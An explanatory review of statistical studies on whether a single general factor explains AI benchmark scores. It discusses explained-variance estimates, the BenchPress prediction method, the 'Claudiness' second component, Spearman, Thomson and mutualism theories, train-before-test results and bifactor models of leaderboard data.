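Lin and Michailidis warn that correlated residuals can also create extra factors. They studied weekly returns of 75 large US financial firms, where one firm's trouble can show up in another firm's shares a week later. Their method estimates these delayed links alongside the factors, to avoid counting a chain of local connections as a market-wide factor.

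### From markets to AI models

The same equation can describe a table of AI scores, with benchmarks as the columns and models as the rows:

| Element | Table of returns | Table of AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Column | An asset | A benchmark |
| Row | A date | A model |
| Factor value | A shock common to many assets on that date | An ability of that model |
| Loading | The asset's sensitivity to the shock | The benchmark's sensitivity to the ability |
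| Residual | News about one asset | A model's unusual strength or weakness on one benchmark |

A wide range of ability among AI models corresponds to a volatile factor in markets. If ten benchmarks behave like the ten assets, and the table covers only leading models whose ability has a variance of 1, the first component carries 55% of the variance. Adding small and old models until the variance of ability reaches 4 raises that share to 82%, though the benchmarks measure the same things as before. Researchers who compare explained shares between two tables therefore need to know how much the models in each table vary in ability.

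Changed loadings would mean that a benchmark's scores had begun to depend differently on ability, for example because most models now score near the top. A new factor could appear if developers started training a skill that earlier models lacked. Either could happen between model generations. Pooling the generations could then make a change in loadings look like a new factor, as pooling returns from calm and crisis periods does.

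The biggest practical difference is that markets supply thousands of dated returns for the same assets, while an AI table usually has one row per model, with the release date as the only natural time variable. With 20 benchmarks and 80 models, a component can carry 11% of the variance by chance. Splitting the models into an early and a late half to look for a break raises this to 15%. Each half would also be much smaller than the simulated panels on which Pelger and Xiong's test already missed a third of the changes. Public leaderboards include more models, but many are near-duplicates that add little information.

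Benchmark scores also differ from returns because a return is a change from one date to the next, while a score is a level, and levels have tended to rise with each generation of models. Analysts can't simply take differences between scores, because there is no single model to follow from month to month. They could compare successive models from the same developer, but that would leave even fewer rows of data.

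Some financial methods may still carry over to AI. Alouadi and Lehalle estimate a company's loadings from characteristics such as its size, debts and industry, so they can do this for a newly listed share with no past returns. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate a new model's ability from its training compute or its developer's earlier models before anyone had tested it. Pelger and Xiong's approach to changing loadings is harder to transfer because it relies on states that recur, combining dates from separate periods of stress. Each model generation occurs only once, so researchers can't enlarge their sample in this way.

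## How much of the difference between AI models does one factor explain?

Researchers estimate that one factor explains from about two thirds to more than nine tenths of the variation in AI benchmark scores. Some of that range reflects real differences between the models and tests they chose. The rest arises because they divide by different totals and some of their tables of scores are very small.

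### The first estimates

The earliest factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to Kearns, comprehension was the largest, with 33% of the communal variance (the variance the tasks share). It correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

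Three correlated factors may share a general factor. If the remaining pair, reasoning and language modelling, correlated at about 0.47, the first principal component of the three factors would explain (1 + 2 × 0.47)/3, or 65%, of their variance. So an analyst could describe the same scores as three related abilities or as one general ability with some specialisation, much as in the rotation example with mathematics and language tests.

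*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a single factor that explained 85% of the variance. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models. It listed 1,232 models and 60 subtests, 57 of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. Ilić kept a subtest only if at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more on it, just above the 25% expected from guessing. That left 22 subtests, 19 of them from MMLU, with an average correlation of 0.84.

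A second factor would have raised the share explained from 85.4% to 87%. Parallel analysis supported keeping it, but Ilić rejected it because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and made little sense. In a separate table of 88 models' scores on the ten tests of GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tasks, one factor also explained 85%.

As a check, Ilić repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten subtests and extracted a factor from each. The models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. This adds little support for a single underlying ability, because it follows almost entirely from the high correlations between subtests. When tests correlate at 0.84, the averages of any two separate sets of ten correlate at 8.4/(1 + 9 × 0.84), or 0.98, whatever produces the correlations.

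Ilić and Gignac returned to the leaderboard in March 2024 with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies the factors in advance and tests how well they fit. Kearns reports that their "artificial general ability" factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the variance, which is consistent with that loading (0.81² = 0.656). *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) attributes a figure of 85% to the 591-model study, but that figure comes from Ilić's 2023 paper.

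### Newer models and harder tests

A single factor still dominated in 2026, although models and benchmarks had both changed a great deal. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The benchmarks included graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks with tools. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance.

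Individual benchmarks varied widely around the average. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading at 0.943. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, had the lowest at 0.768. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor explained 89% of the variance on the first and 59% on the second.

The research group Epoch AI publishes correlations between benchmarks instead of the share of variance that one factor explains. Its median rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.73. Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. If 17 benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.73, the first component would explain 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The match is only rough, because each pair of benchmarks has its own set of shared models,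 sometimes as few as five. If the true correlation were 0.73, the correlation measured on five models could easily be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.98.

Benchmarks on the same subject correlate slightly more than benchmarks on different subjects. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. If there were four benchmarks in each category and these correlations held for every pair, the first component would explain 72% of the variance. Three further components, contrasting the categories with one another, would explain 4% each, so subject matter makes only a small difference compared with the general component.

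### BenchPress: predicting hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked whether developers need to run every benchmark on a new model, now that releases often come with 40 or more scores. They gathered published scores from release announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. In May 2026 the raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells held a score. They merged near-identical versions of models and benchmarks, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the table's cells.

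To find the rank of this table, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them with different numbers of components. Their method, Soft-Impute, repeatedly re-estimates the missing scores from the components. The error on the hidden scores was lowest with two components and rose with more. On the logit scale, two components also worked best in a harder test, where they predicted newer models' scores using components learned from older models.

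This is better evidence than the share of variance explained, because extra components can make predictions worse. But it doesn't show that models have only two abilities. With more than three quarters of the cells empty, estimating a real third factor could add more error than it removes.

For a second check, Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran PCA on parts of the table with no missing scores. Requiring more benchmarks in common left fewer models:

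| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These shares are high partly because the tables are so small. Six models can vary along at most five components, and four benchmarks along at most four. Even if the scores were unrelated and had equal variances, the first component would typically explain 35–40% of the variance in tables of these shapes, and the first two together about 60–65%.

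The real shares are far above those levels, so chance does not explain the dominant first component. But six or seven models are too few to tell whether it accounts for 80% or 90% of the variance. The paper also gives a "stable rank" for each subtable, between 1.11 and 1.28, but this is 1 divided by the first component's share, so it adds no evidence.

#### What the two components weight

To interpret the components, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled the gaps in their table with a two-component model and analysed the completed table. All 133 benchmarks load on the first component with the same sign. The loadings run from 0.042 to 0.097, and equal loadings would each be 0.087, so the component is close to a plain average. The leading models of May 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score highest on it, and small models such as Llama 3.2 1B score lowest.

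The second component contrasts tests of long documents and programming with tests of competition mathematics and web research by AI agents. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score higher on it than the much stronger GPT-5.5.

The completed table can't be used to determine how many components there are, because a two-component model filled in more than three quarters of its entries. Those entries could also make the first component look more general than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore compared the models' scores on the first component with the published scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it. The published scores also helped determine the component, so the check is not fully independent, but the filled-in entries alone did not create the pattern.

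#### How accurate the predictions are

BenchPress, the prediction method from this work, applies the logit transform and standardises each benchmark. It then adds the model's average level, the benchmark's average level and a correction from two components. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, but this formula uses three per model: its average level and its values on the two components.

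With half of each model's known scores hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points on the benchmarks' original scales, most of which run from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5, given the scores of five similar models, made the same predictions with a median error of 4.7 points when the names of the models and benchmarks were hidden, and 3.5 when they were shown. The names may have let it draw on published results it had memorised, so its lower error doesn't necessarily come from structure that BenchPress missed.

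In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then used a few of the new model's scores to predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures make BenchPress look more accurate than it is, because the calculation includes the revealed scores and counts them as perfect predictions. For a model with 25 published scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero, so only one in six of the actual predictions has an error below the reported median. With five scores revealed, 20% of the errors are zero, so the typical error on an unseen score must be larger than 4.83 points.

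The same problem affects the paper's main result, that a model's scores on five benchmarks predict its other scores to within 3.93 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn that the choice may not suit other data.

Another experiment with BenchPress supports a general factor more directly. BenchPress had to predict each benchmark score without seeing any others from the same category, so it predicted a mathematics score, for example, without any other mathematics benchmarks. Across 43 benchmarks, its error did not increase significantly. Hiding the benchmarks most correlated with the target did increase the error, whatever their subject.

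### Shares of different totals

*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) scored 83 models on eight Danish-language tasks, including questions from Denmark's citizenship test. One principal component explained 75% of the total variance in the scores. The paper also reports 93% for a first factor and 7% for a second from the same scores, but some published percentages, including these two, are not shares of the total variance.

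The two figures can't be shares of the same total, because no single factor can explain more variance than the first principal component. The two factors' shares add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of the variance that the factors jointly explain. Holm and colleagues give similar figures for four other leaderboards, including 97% for 2,859 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. These figures aren't comparable with the 66% from Ilić and Gignac.

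Another possible denominator is a table's squared norm, the sum of the squares of all its entries. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) estimated the abilities of 30 models in ten categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, from 81,150 votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Three components explained about 95% of the squared norm of the resulting table.

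A share of the squared norm is a share of the variance only if every column has an average of zero. In a table of unrelated benchmarks that all have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the average squared entry is 70² + 10² = 5,000, of which the mean contributes 4,900. The first component of the raw table would therefore explain about 98% of the squared norm, even though the benchmarks are unrelated.

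Li and colleagues' statistical model requires the abilities in each category to sum to zero. If their table follows this rule, the 95% is a share of variance after all. But it covers three components combined, so it doesn't show exactly how much the first one explains.

The main results, with the share of total variance where the study gives one, are:

| Study | Models | Tests | Period | Method | Result |
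|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 2023 | Factor analysis | Three factors; the largest has 33% of communal variance |
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | 2023 | Factor analysis | 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | 2023 | Factor analysis | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | March 2024 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | January 2025 | PCA | 75% |
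| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 or 17 | Models from 2019 to 2025 | Rank correlations | Median correlation 0.73 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 2026 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | May 2026 | PCA on complete subtables | 78–90% |
| Li and colleagues | 30 | 10 | 2025 | Components of estimated abilities | Three components: 95% of squared norm |

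### Which tests and which models

Estimates of the share of total variance that one factor explains range from 66% to 90%. PCA gives slightly higher figures than factor analysis, but the choice of tests and models affects them more.

Ilić drew most of the 22 subtests from one exam with one answer format, which makes high correlations between them more likely. Dropping the hardest subtests probably also raised the share of the differences between models that one factor explains. When most models are guessing on a subtest, their scores differ mainly by luck, so those scores correlate only weakly with scores on other subtests.

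Adding tests that measure something unusual can lower the share of the difference between models that one factor explains. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. The puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, a factor extracted from popular benchmarks describes what those benchmarks have in common, and they are not a random sample of mental tasks.

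One factor explains a larger share of the difference between models when the models cover a wide range. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete. Its data for that benchmark run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

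Near-duplicate models can raise or lower the explained share, because extra copies give some base models more weight. Ilić included every model on the leaderboard, while Ilić and Gignac removed most of the entries they started with. The explained share was lower in the second study, but the tests were also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duplicates.

The studies differ too much for their figures of 85% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 75% in 2026 to be evidence of a trend. Finding one would require using the same tests throughout and comparing groups of models with a similar range of ability.

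### What one factor leaves out for a single model

Explained shares use squared differences, which makes the unexplained part look small. In score points, the standard deviation of what remains is

standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − explained share).

If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, a factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves a residual standard deviation of 10 points. The factor therefore only halves the typical error compared with guessing the average score for every model. On ten such benchmarks, a model would typically score more than 10 points above or below the factor's prediction on about three. The residual standard deviation would be 11.7 points if the factor explained 66% of the variance, and 6.3 points if it explained 90%.

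The leaderboard data from Ilić make it possible to do this calculation with real spreads. The results are approximate, because the explained shares come from rank correlations while the standard deviations are in points:

| Test | Standard deviation of scores | Share explained | Residual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing (MMLU) | 25.5 points | 96% | 5.1 points |
| High-school world history (MMLU) | 23.3 points | 94% | 5.7 points |
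| HellaSwag | 19.5 points | 89% | 6.5 points |
| Professional medicine (MMLU) | 15.0 points | 78% | 7.0 points |
| College mathematics (MMLU) | 5.6 points | 54% | 3.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 6.8 points | 32% | 5.6 points |

The factor explains three times as large a share of the variance in marketing scores as in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But it predicts a single model's score about equally well on both, to within five or six points. The shares differ mainly because marketing scores vary far more between models. A low share can therefore mean that the models barely differ on a test, and even when the share is high, the prediction errors can be large enough to matter when choosing between two models.

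Some of the unexplained variation is noise. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points from chance alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test with identical prompts can move a score by one to three points, and that using different testing software can move it by more than five. BenchPress has a median error of 4.6 points, so much of its error may come from inconsistency in the published scores. Some of its errors were much larger than the median, and the typical error varied about fortyfold across models.

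Errors of this size matter most for close competitors. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs that were not tied. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also give the number of pairs in each group, which implies an accuracy of about 56% for models less than five points apart, only slightly better than chance. That estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.

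## What do the factors in AI scores stand for?

A single factor can describe most of the differences between AI models without explaining where they come from. Psychologists have argued over the same problem in human test scores for more than a century. They have proposed three main explanations for a general factor, and all three can account for the same table of correlations.

### Three explanations for a general factor

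Spearman believed that performance on each test depends on one general ability and on a specific ability that matters only for that test. Psychologists call a general factor like this reflective because they treat it as a cause of the scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that a formative factor is instead a consequence of the scores. A household's total spending is formative, since it sums up purchases but doesn't cause them.

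Thomson showed that a general factor could be formative. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he pointed out that Spearman had assumed that narrower abilities never overlap. If one ability contributes to tests a, b and c, and another to tests c, d and e, then test c depends on both. With enough such overlaps, a whole set of tests can correlate as though they shared one ability. According to *A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, Thomson began with dice experiments and later arrived at his simpler "sampling theory", in which each test depends on a random sample from a large pool of abilities.

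Suppose there are N independent abilities, each with a variance of 1, and each test draws on a random fraction p of them. A model's score is the sum of its levels on the abilities that the test uses, so each score has a variance of Np. A fraction p of the first test's abilities will also appear in the second test. The two tests therefore share about Np² abilities, which is also their covariance, and their correlation is

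Np² / Np = p.

With 1,000 abilities and p = 0.7, each test uses 700 abilities. Any two tests share about 490 of them, so their correlation is about 490/700 = 0.7. The overlap varies by chance, but almost every pair of tests would correlate between 0.68 and 0.72. The resulting correlation table is nearly the same as in the five-benchmark example, where the first component explained 76% of the variance. A single common ability with a loading of 0.84 on every benchmark would also produce this table.

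If two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, their scores correlate at about √(p₁p₂). This equals √p₁ × √p₂, a product of one number from each test, as in a one-factor model, so Thomson's model can also satisfy Spearman's tetrad equation. *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (2016), an old textbook chapter reissued online, describes sets of tests that involved only overlapping abilities but still met Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

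The general factor in Thomson's model is still a real quantity. It is close to the sum of all 1,000 abilities, and that sum correlates with each test at √0.7, or 0.84. An AI model with a high score on this factor is good at many small things, and no single ability accounts for the score.

Han van der Maas and co-authors proposed the third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They argued that abilities start out independent but help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary understands more of what she reads and so learns more facts, which make new words easier to learn. In a simplified version with five abilities, each ability's final level is its starting level plus a sixth of the sum of the other four final levels. Even if the starting levels are independent, with equal variance, each pair of final levels correlates at 0.69 and the first component carries 75% of the variance.

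The explanations do differ in what should happen when someone improves a single narrow ability:

| Explanation | What the tests have in common | Effect of improving one narrow ability |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | One general ability | Only the test that uses the narrow ability improves |
| Thomson (1,000 abilities, p = 0.7) | Overlapping sets of abilities | About 70% of tests improve very slightly |
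| Mutualism (five abilities) | Abilities that help one another grow | A one-point boost eventually adds 1.29 points to that ability and 0.43 to each of the others |

Human research has not settled on any of the three theories. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews the objections and allows that all three may be partly right. The main problem for Spearman's theory is that, after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the general ability is or how it works in the brain. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that Thomson's theory predicts high loadings for tests that draw on many abilities, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too. They also pointed out that brain damage sometimes removes one specific ability. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*,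 returned to Thomson's point that the data never required Spearman's interpretation.

The objection about narrow tests is hard to apply to AI, because a test with a narrow subject can still draw on many abilities. GPQA Diamond, which had the highest loading in the 2026 analysis of ten benchmarks, covers only graduate-level science, but answering a quantum chemistry question may take knowledge, algebra, careful reading and a long chain of reasoning.

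*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of online notes, raises the possibility of a geometric test. If one factor and random noise produced all the scores, the models' expected scores would all lie on a single line, and only noise would move their actual scores off it. Thomson's many abilities would allow the expected scores to lie anywhere. Researchers could average out the noise by testing each model many times. However, Spearman's specific abilities would also move the expected scores off the line, so the test could rule out only the stricter theory that one factor and noise produce all the scores.

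### The second component and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, November 2025), Greg Burnham removed the general factor and looked for clues to it in what remained. He used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 39 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. He kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had scores at several reasoning settings, he took the highest.

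Burnham filled in each missing score by nearest-neighbour imputation, which averages the scores of the five most similar models and gives more weight to the closest ones. He applied the logit transform first and then ran PCA on the completed table.

The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest ranged only from 0.19, for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, to 0.30, for GPQA Diamond. That share of the variance is less than the 66–90% in the studies discussed earlier and the roughly three quarters implied by Epoch AI's own median correlation between benchmarks. The selection of benchmarks and models may explain part of the gap, and errors in the filled-in scores may also have weakened the correlations.

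Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance and the rest within the range of noise. Seven benchmarks accounted for just over 80% of the second component's squared weights:

| Benchmark | What models have to do | Weight | Share of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 | 18% |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 | 14% |
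| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 | 12% |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 | 12% |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 | 11% |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from pictures | −0.28 | 8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 | 7% |

Burnham first thought that a high score on the component meant a model was good at agentic tasks, in which it takes many steps with tools, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague looked at the same results and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest component scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude: two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Burnham therefore named the component "Claudiness".

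The mathematics part of the description is weak. It depends on one benchmark with 7% of the squared weights, while two other mathematics tests, OTIS Mock AIME and the easier tiers of FrontierMath, are not among the most heavily weighted. Burnham could also just as well have reversed the component's sign and called it "GPT-ness" instead of "Claudiness", because the five models at the bottom were all from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two releases of GPT-4o and o4-mini). The lists are better evidence of a contrast between two developers than of a trait of one.

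Imputation may have strengthened the contrast. If a Claude model had no OSWorld score, its nearest neighbours may have included other Claude models, and its estimated score would then have followed the family's typical profile. Unless the random tables in the parallel analysis had the same gaps and were imputed the same way, the threshold for the second component was probably too low. However, BenchPress used a larger table and a different imputation method, and its second component also placed two Claude Sonnet models above the much stronger GPT-5.5.

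### Deep or contingent?

Burnham offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve all of them.

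The deep explanation is close to Spearman's. The contingent explanation differs from Thomson's because the common cause is the developer's effort, and the tests don't need to overlap. If effort accounts for half the variance in each of 40 otherwise unrelated skills, any two skills correlate at 0.5 and the first component explains 51% of the variance. That is about what Burnham found, and it requires no transfer between skills.

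Some AI systems have been narrow and others more general. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and soon outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

Burnham considers Claudiness "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests a limit to how much gains in one skill transfer to another. He says this evidence is not very strong, and there are good reasons to give it even less weight than he does.

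A reliable second component would refute the strictest form of the deep explanation, in which only general ability can vary. But Spearman's theory always allowed for specific abilities, and a milder deep explanation, in which developers can also add some specialised skills, would account for a second component too. The component would favour the contingent explanation only if it were more likely under that explanation than under the milder deep one, and it isn't clear that it is. If each developer's priorities affected scores in a different way, one might even expect several such components rather than one that is barely distinguishable from noise.

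The second component is also weak evidence about what produces the first. Anthropic may have deliberately traded vision for agentic skill even if both skills depend mostly on a common ability. To tell whether they do, we would need to know how much training on one kind of task improves performance on others, which a table of finished models' scores doesn't show.

Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent world. Developers buy reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises tasks from a particular industry and receives a score for each attempt. They would have less reason to buy them if only general ability mattered. But he notes that this training might also transfer widely.

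In the contingent world, broad progress would continue only while developers could afford to work on everything at once, because, Burnham writes, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models do well on a benchmark because their developers happened to train them on similar material, as a student might do well after practising past papers. To remove that advantage, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 openly available models from six families the same practice material before each test.

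The researchers used 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on up to 50,000 examples for five passes. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on a separate validation set. This produced 1,464 trained models, each of which was tested only on the benchmark it was trained for.

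The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, meaning two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With it, the average was 0.76, meaning they agreed on 88%. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier was a question-answering test called NQ-Open, whose average τ rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately without the extra training, and their τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

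The first principal component became more dominant as well:

| Models | Preparation | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | None | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| All 61 | Same for all | 86% | 7% | 2% |
| 26 Qwen models | None | 74% | 9% | 5% |
| 26 Qwen models | Same for all | 93% | 2% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the table after training as "essentially rank one", which is an overstatement for the full set of models. The second component accounts for 7% of the total variance. This is well above the random-matrix threshold for a table of this shape, which is about 1.6% after adjusting for the variance left after the first component.

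The extra training might have created the agreement by making the models more alike, so the researchers looked for the same ranking beforehand. Before the extra training, they ranked the models by how well they predicted text published in 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, this ranking matched the later benchmark rankings with an average τ of 0.78, so the common factor was already present. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning improving benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

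These results are evidence against the strongest version of the contingent explanation, in which scores rise together only because of developers' task-specific work. Giving every model the same task-specific work made the general factor stronger, whereas it should have become weaker if that explanation were right. The experiment also suggests that much of what the later components measure is uneven preparation, and Claudiness could be an example.

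The first component's larger share after equal practice doesn't show which of Spearman, Thomson and mutualism is right. Removing a source of differences on single benchmarks raises that share whatever produces the component. A model that had learned more of Thomson's small abilities in its original training would also do better on every test after equal practice. The missing experiment is to train models on one benchmark and test them on the others, which would measure transfer directly.

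Several features of the study could also have made the common factor look stronger. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a wide range of ability raises the first component's share. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the models may have partly learned the answer format during training. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which training gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. The models were much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, whose developers don't easily allow this kind of training.

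Later work has extended the method. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that, under mild conditions, giving all models the same training leads to a stable outcome in which their ranking matches their underlying quality. The method needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. Heckel's *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks* proposes a version for those benchmarks that uses reinforcement learning.

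### Which structure fits 4,000 models?

Researchers can also write down rival structures in advance and see which one fits. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this by applying confirmatory factor analysis to individual questions, for 4,287 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), hard reasoning tasks (BBH), reasoning over long stories (MuSR), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) and following instructions (IFEval).

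The researchers compared six structures:

- independent factors: one ability per benchmark, all unrelated
- one general factor: a single ability behind every question
- hierarchical: one ability per benchmark, with a general ability behind them all
- correlated factors: one ability per benchmark, free to correlate in any pattern
- bifactor: each question depends on a general ability and on a separate ability for its benchmark, all of them uncorrelated
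- correlated bifactor: the same, except that the benchmark abilities may correlate with one another

Fitting thousands of questions at once would have taken too much computing power, so they drew 400 small random samples of questions and fitted all six structures to each. They measured fit partly with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 0 if a structure fits no better than assuming all questions are unrelated and 1 if it fits perfectly, with 0.95 conventionally considered good. As a control, they shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. They also tested how well each structure predicted answers that had not been used to fit it, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

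| Structure | CFI | CFI after shuffling questions | AUC on unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | Unaffected | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure. It fitted better than every simpler structure in all the samples and predicted unseen answers as well as any other structure. The correlated bifactor structure had a higher CFI but predicted much worse, which suggests that it overfitted the data. Independent factors fitted worst by far, although they are implicit in leaderboards that report each benchmark as a separate skill.

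No structure reached a CFI of 0.95. All but the independent factors met the usual standard of 0.06 or less for the root-mean-square error of approximation. Hardy and colleagues warn that statisticians worked out these cut-offs for much smaller studies, so neither result is decisive.

A bifactor structure that assigned questions to benchmarks at random fitted about as well as a hierarchical structure with the correct assignment, so knowing which benchmark a question came from adds little once the general factor is included. In all the structures, some pairs of questions remained more closely related than the factors could explain, perhaps because some models share a tendency that raises or lowers their scores on both.

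The benchmark-specific factors were also hard to measure. In the bifactor structure, the general factor had a median reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The factors for instruction following and mathematics reached 0.68 and 0.62, but the other four were below 0.3. Larger samples of questions would raise these figures.

The bifactor structure fits well, but this is only weak evidence for a single underlying ability. Thomson's overlapping abilities would also produce a general factor, with extra correlation within any benchmark whose questions are similar. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether they do the same for language models.

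### How much of a ranking is noise?

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in the leaderboard's scores by source. They grouped the models by architecture, by contributor (the account that submitted the model) and by deployment type, such as whether it was a chat model. The largest source was benchmark difficulty, with 43% of the variance. It cannot change a ranking within a benchmark, because a hard benchmark lowers everyone's scores. Combining the remaining terms gives this division:

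| Source | Share of all variance | Share without benchmark difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups of models that hold on every benchmark | 27% | 48% |
| Differences between groups that depend on the benchmark | 15% | 26% |
| Remainder | 15% | 26% |

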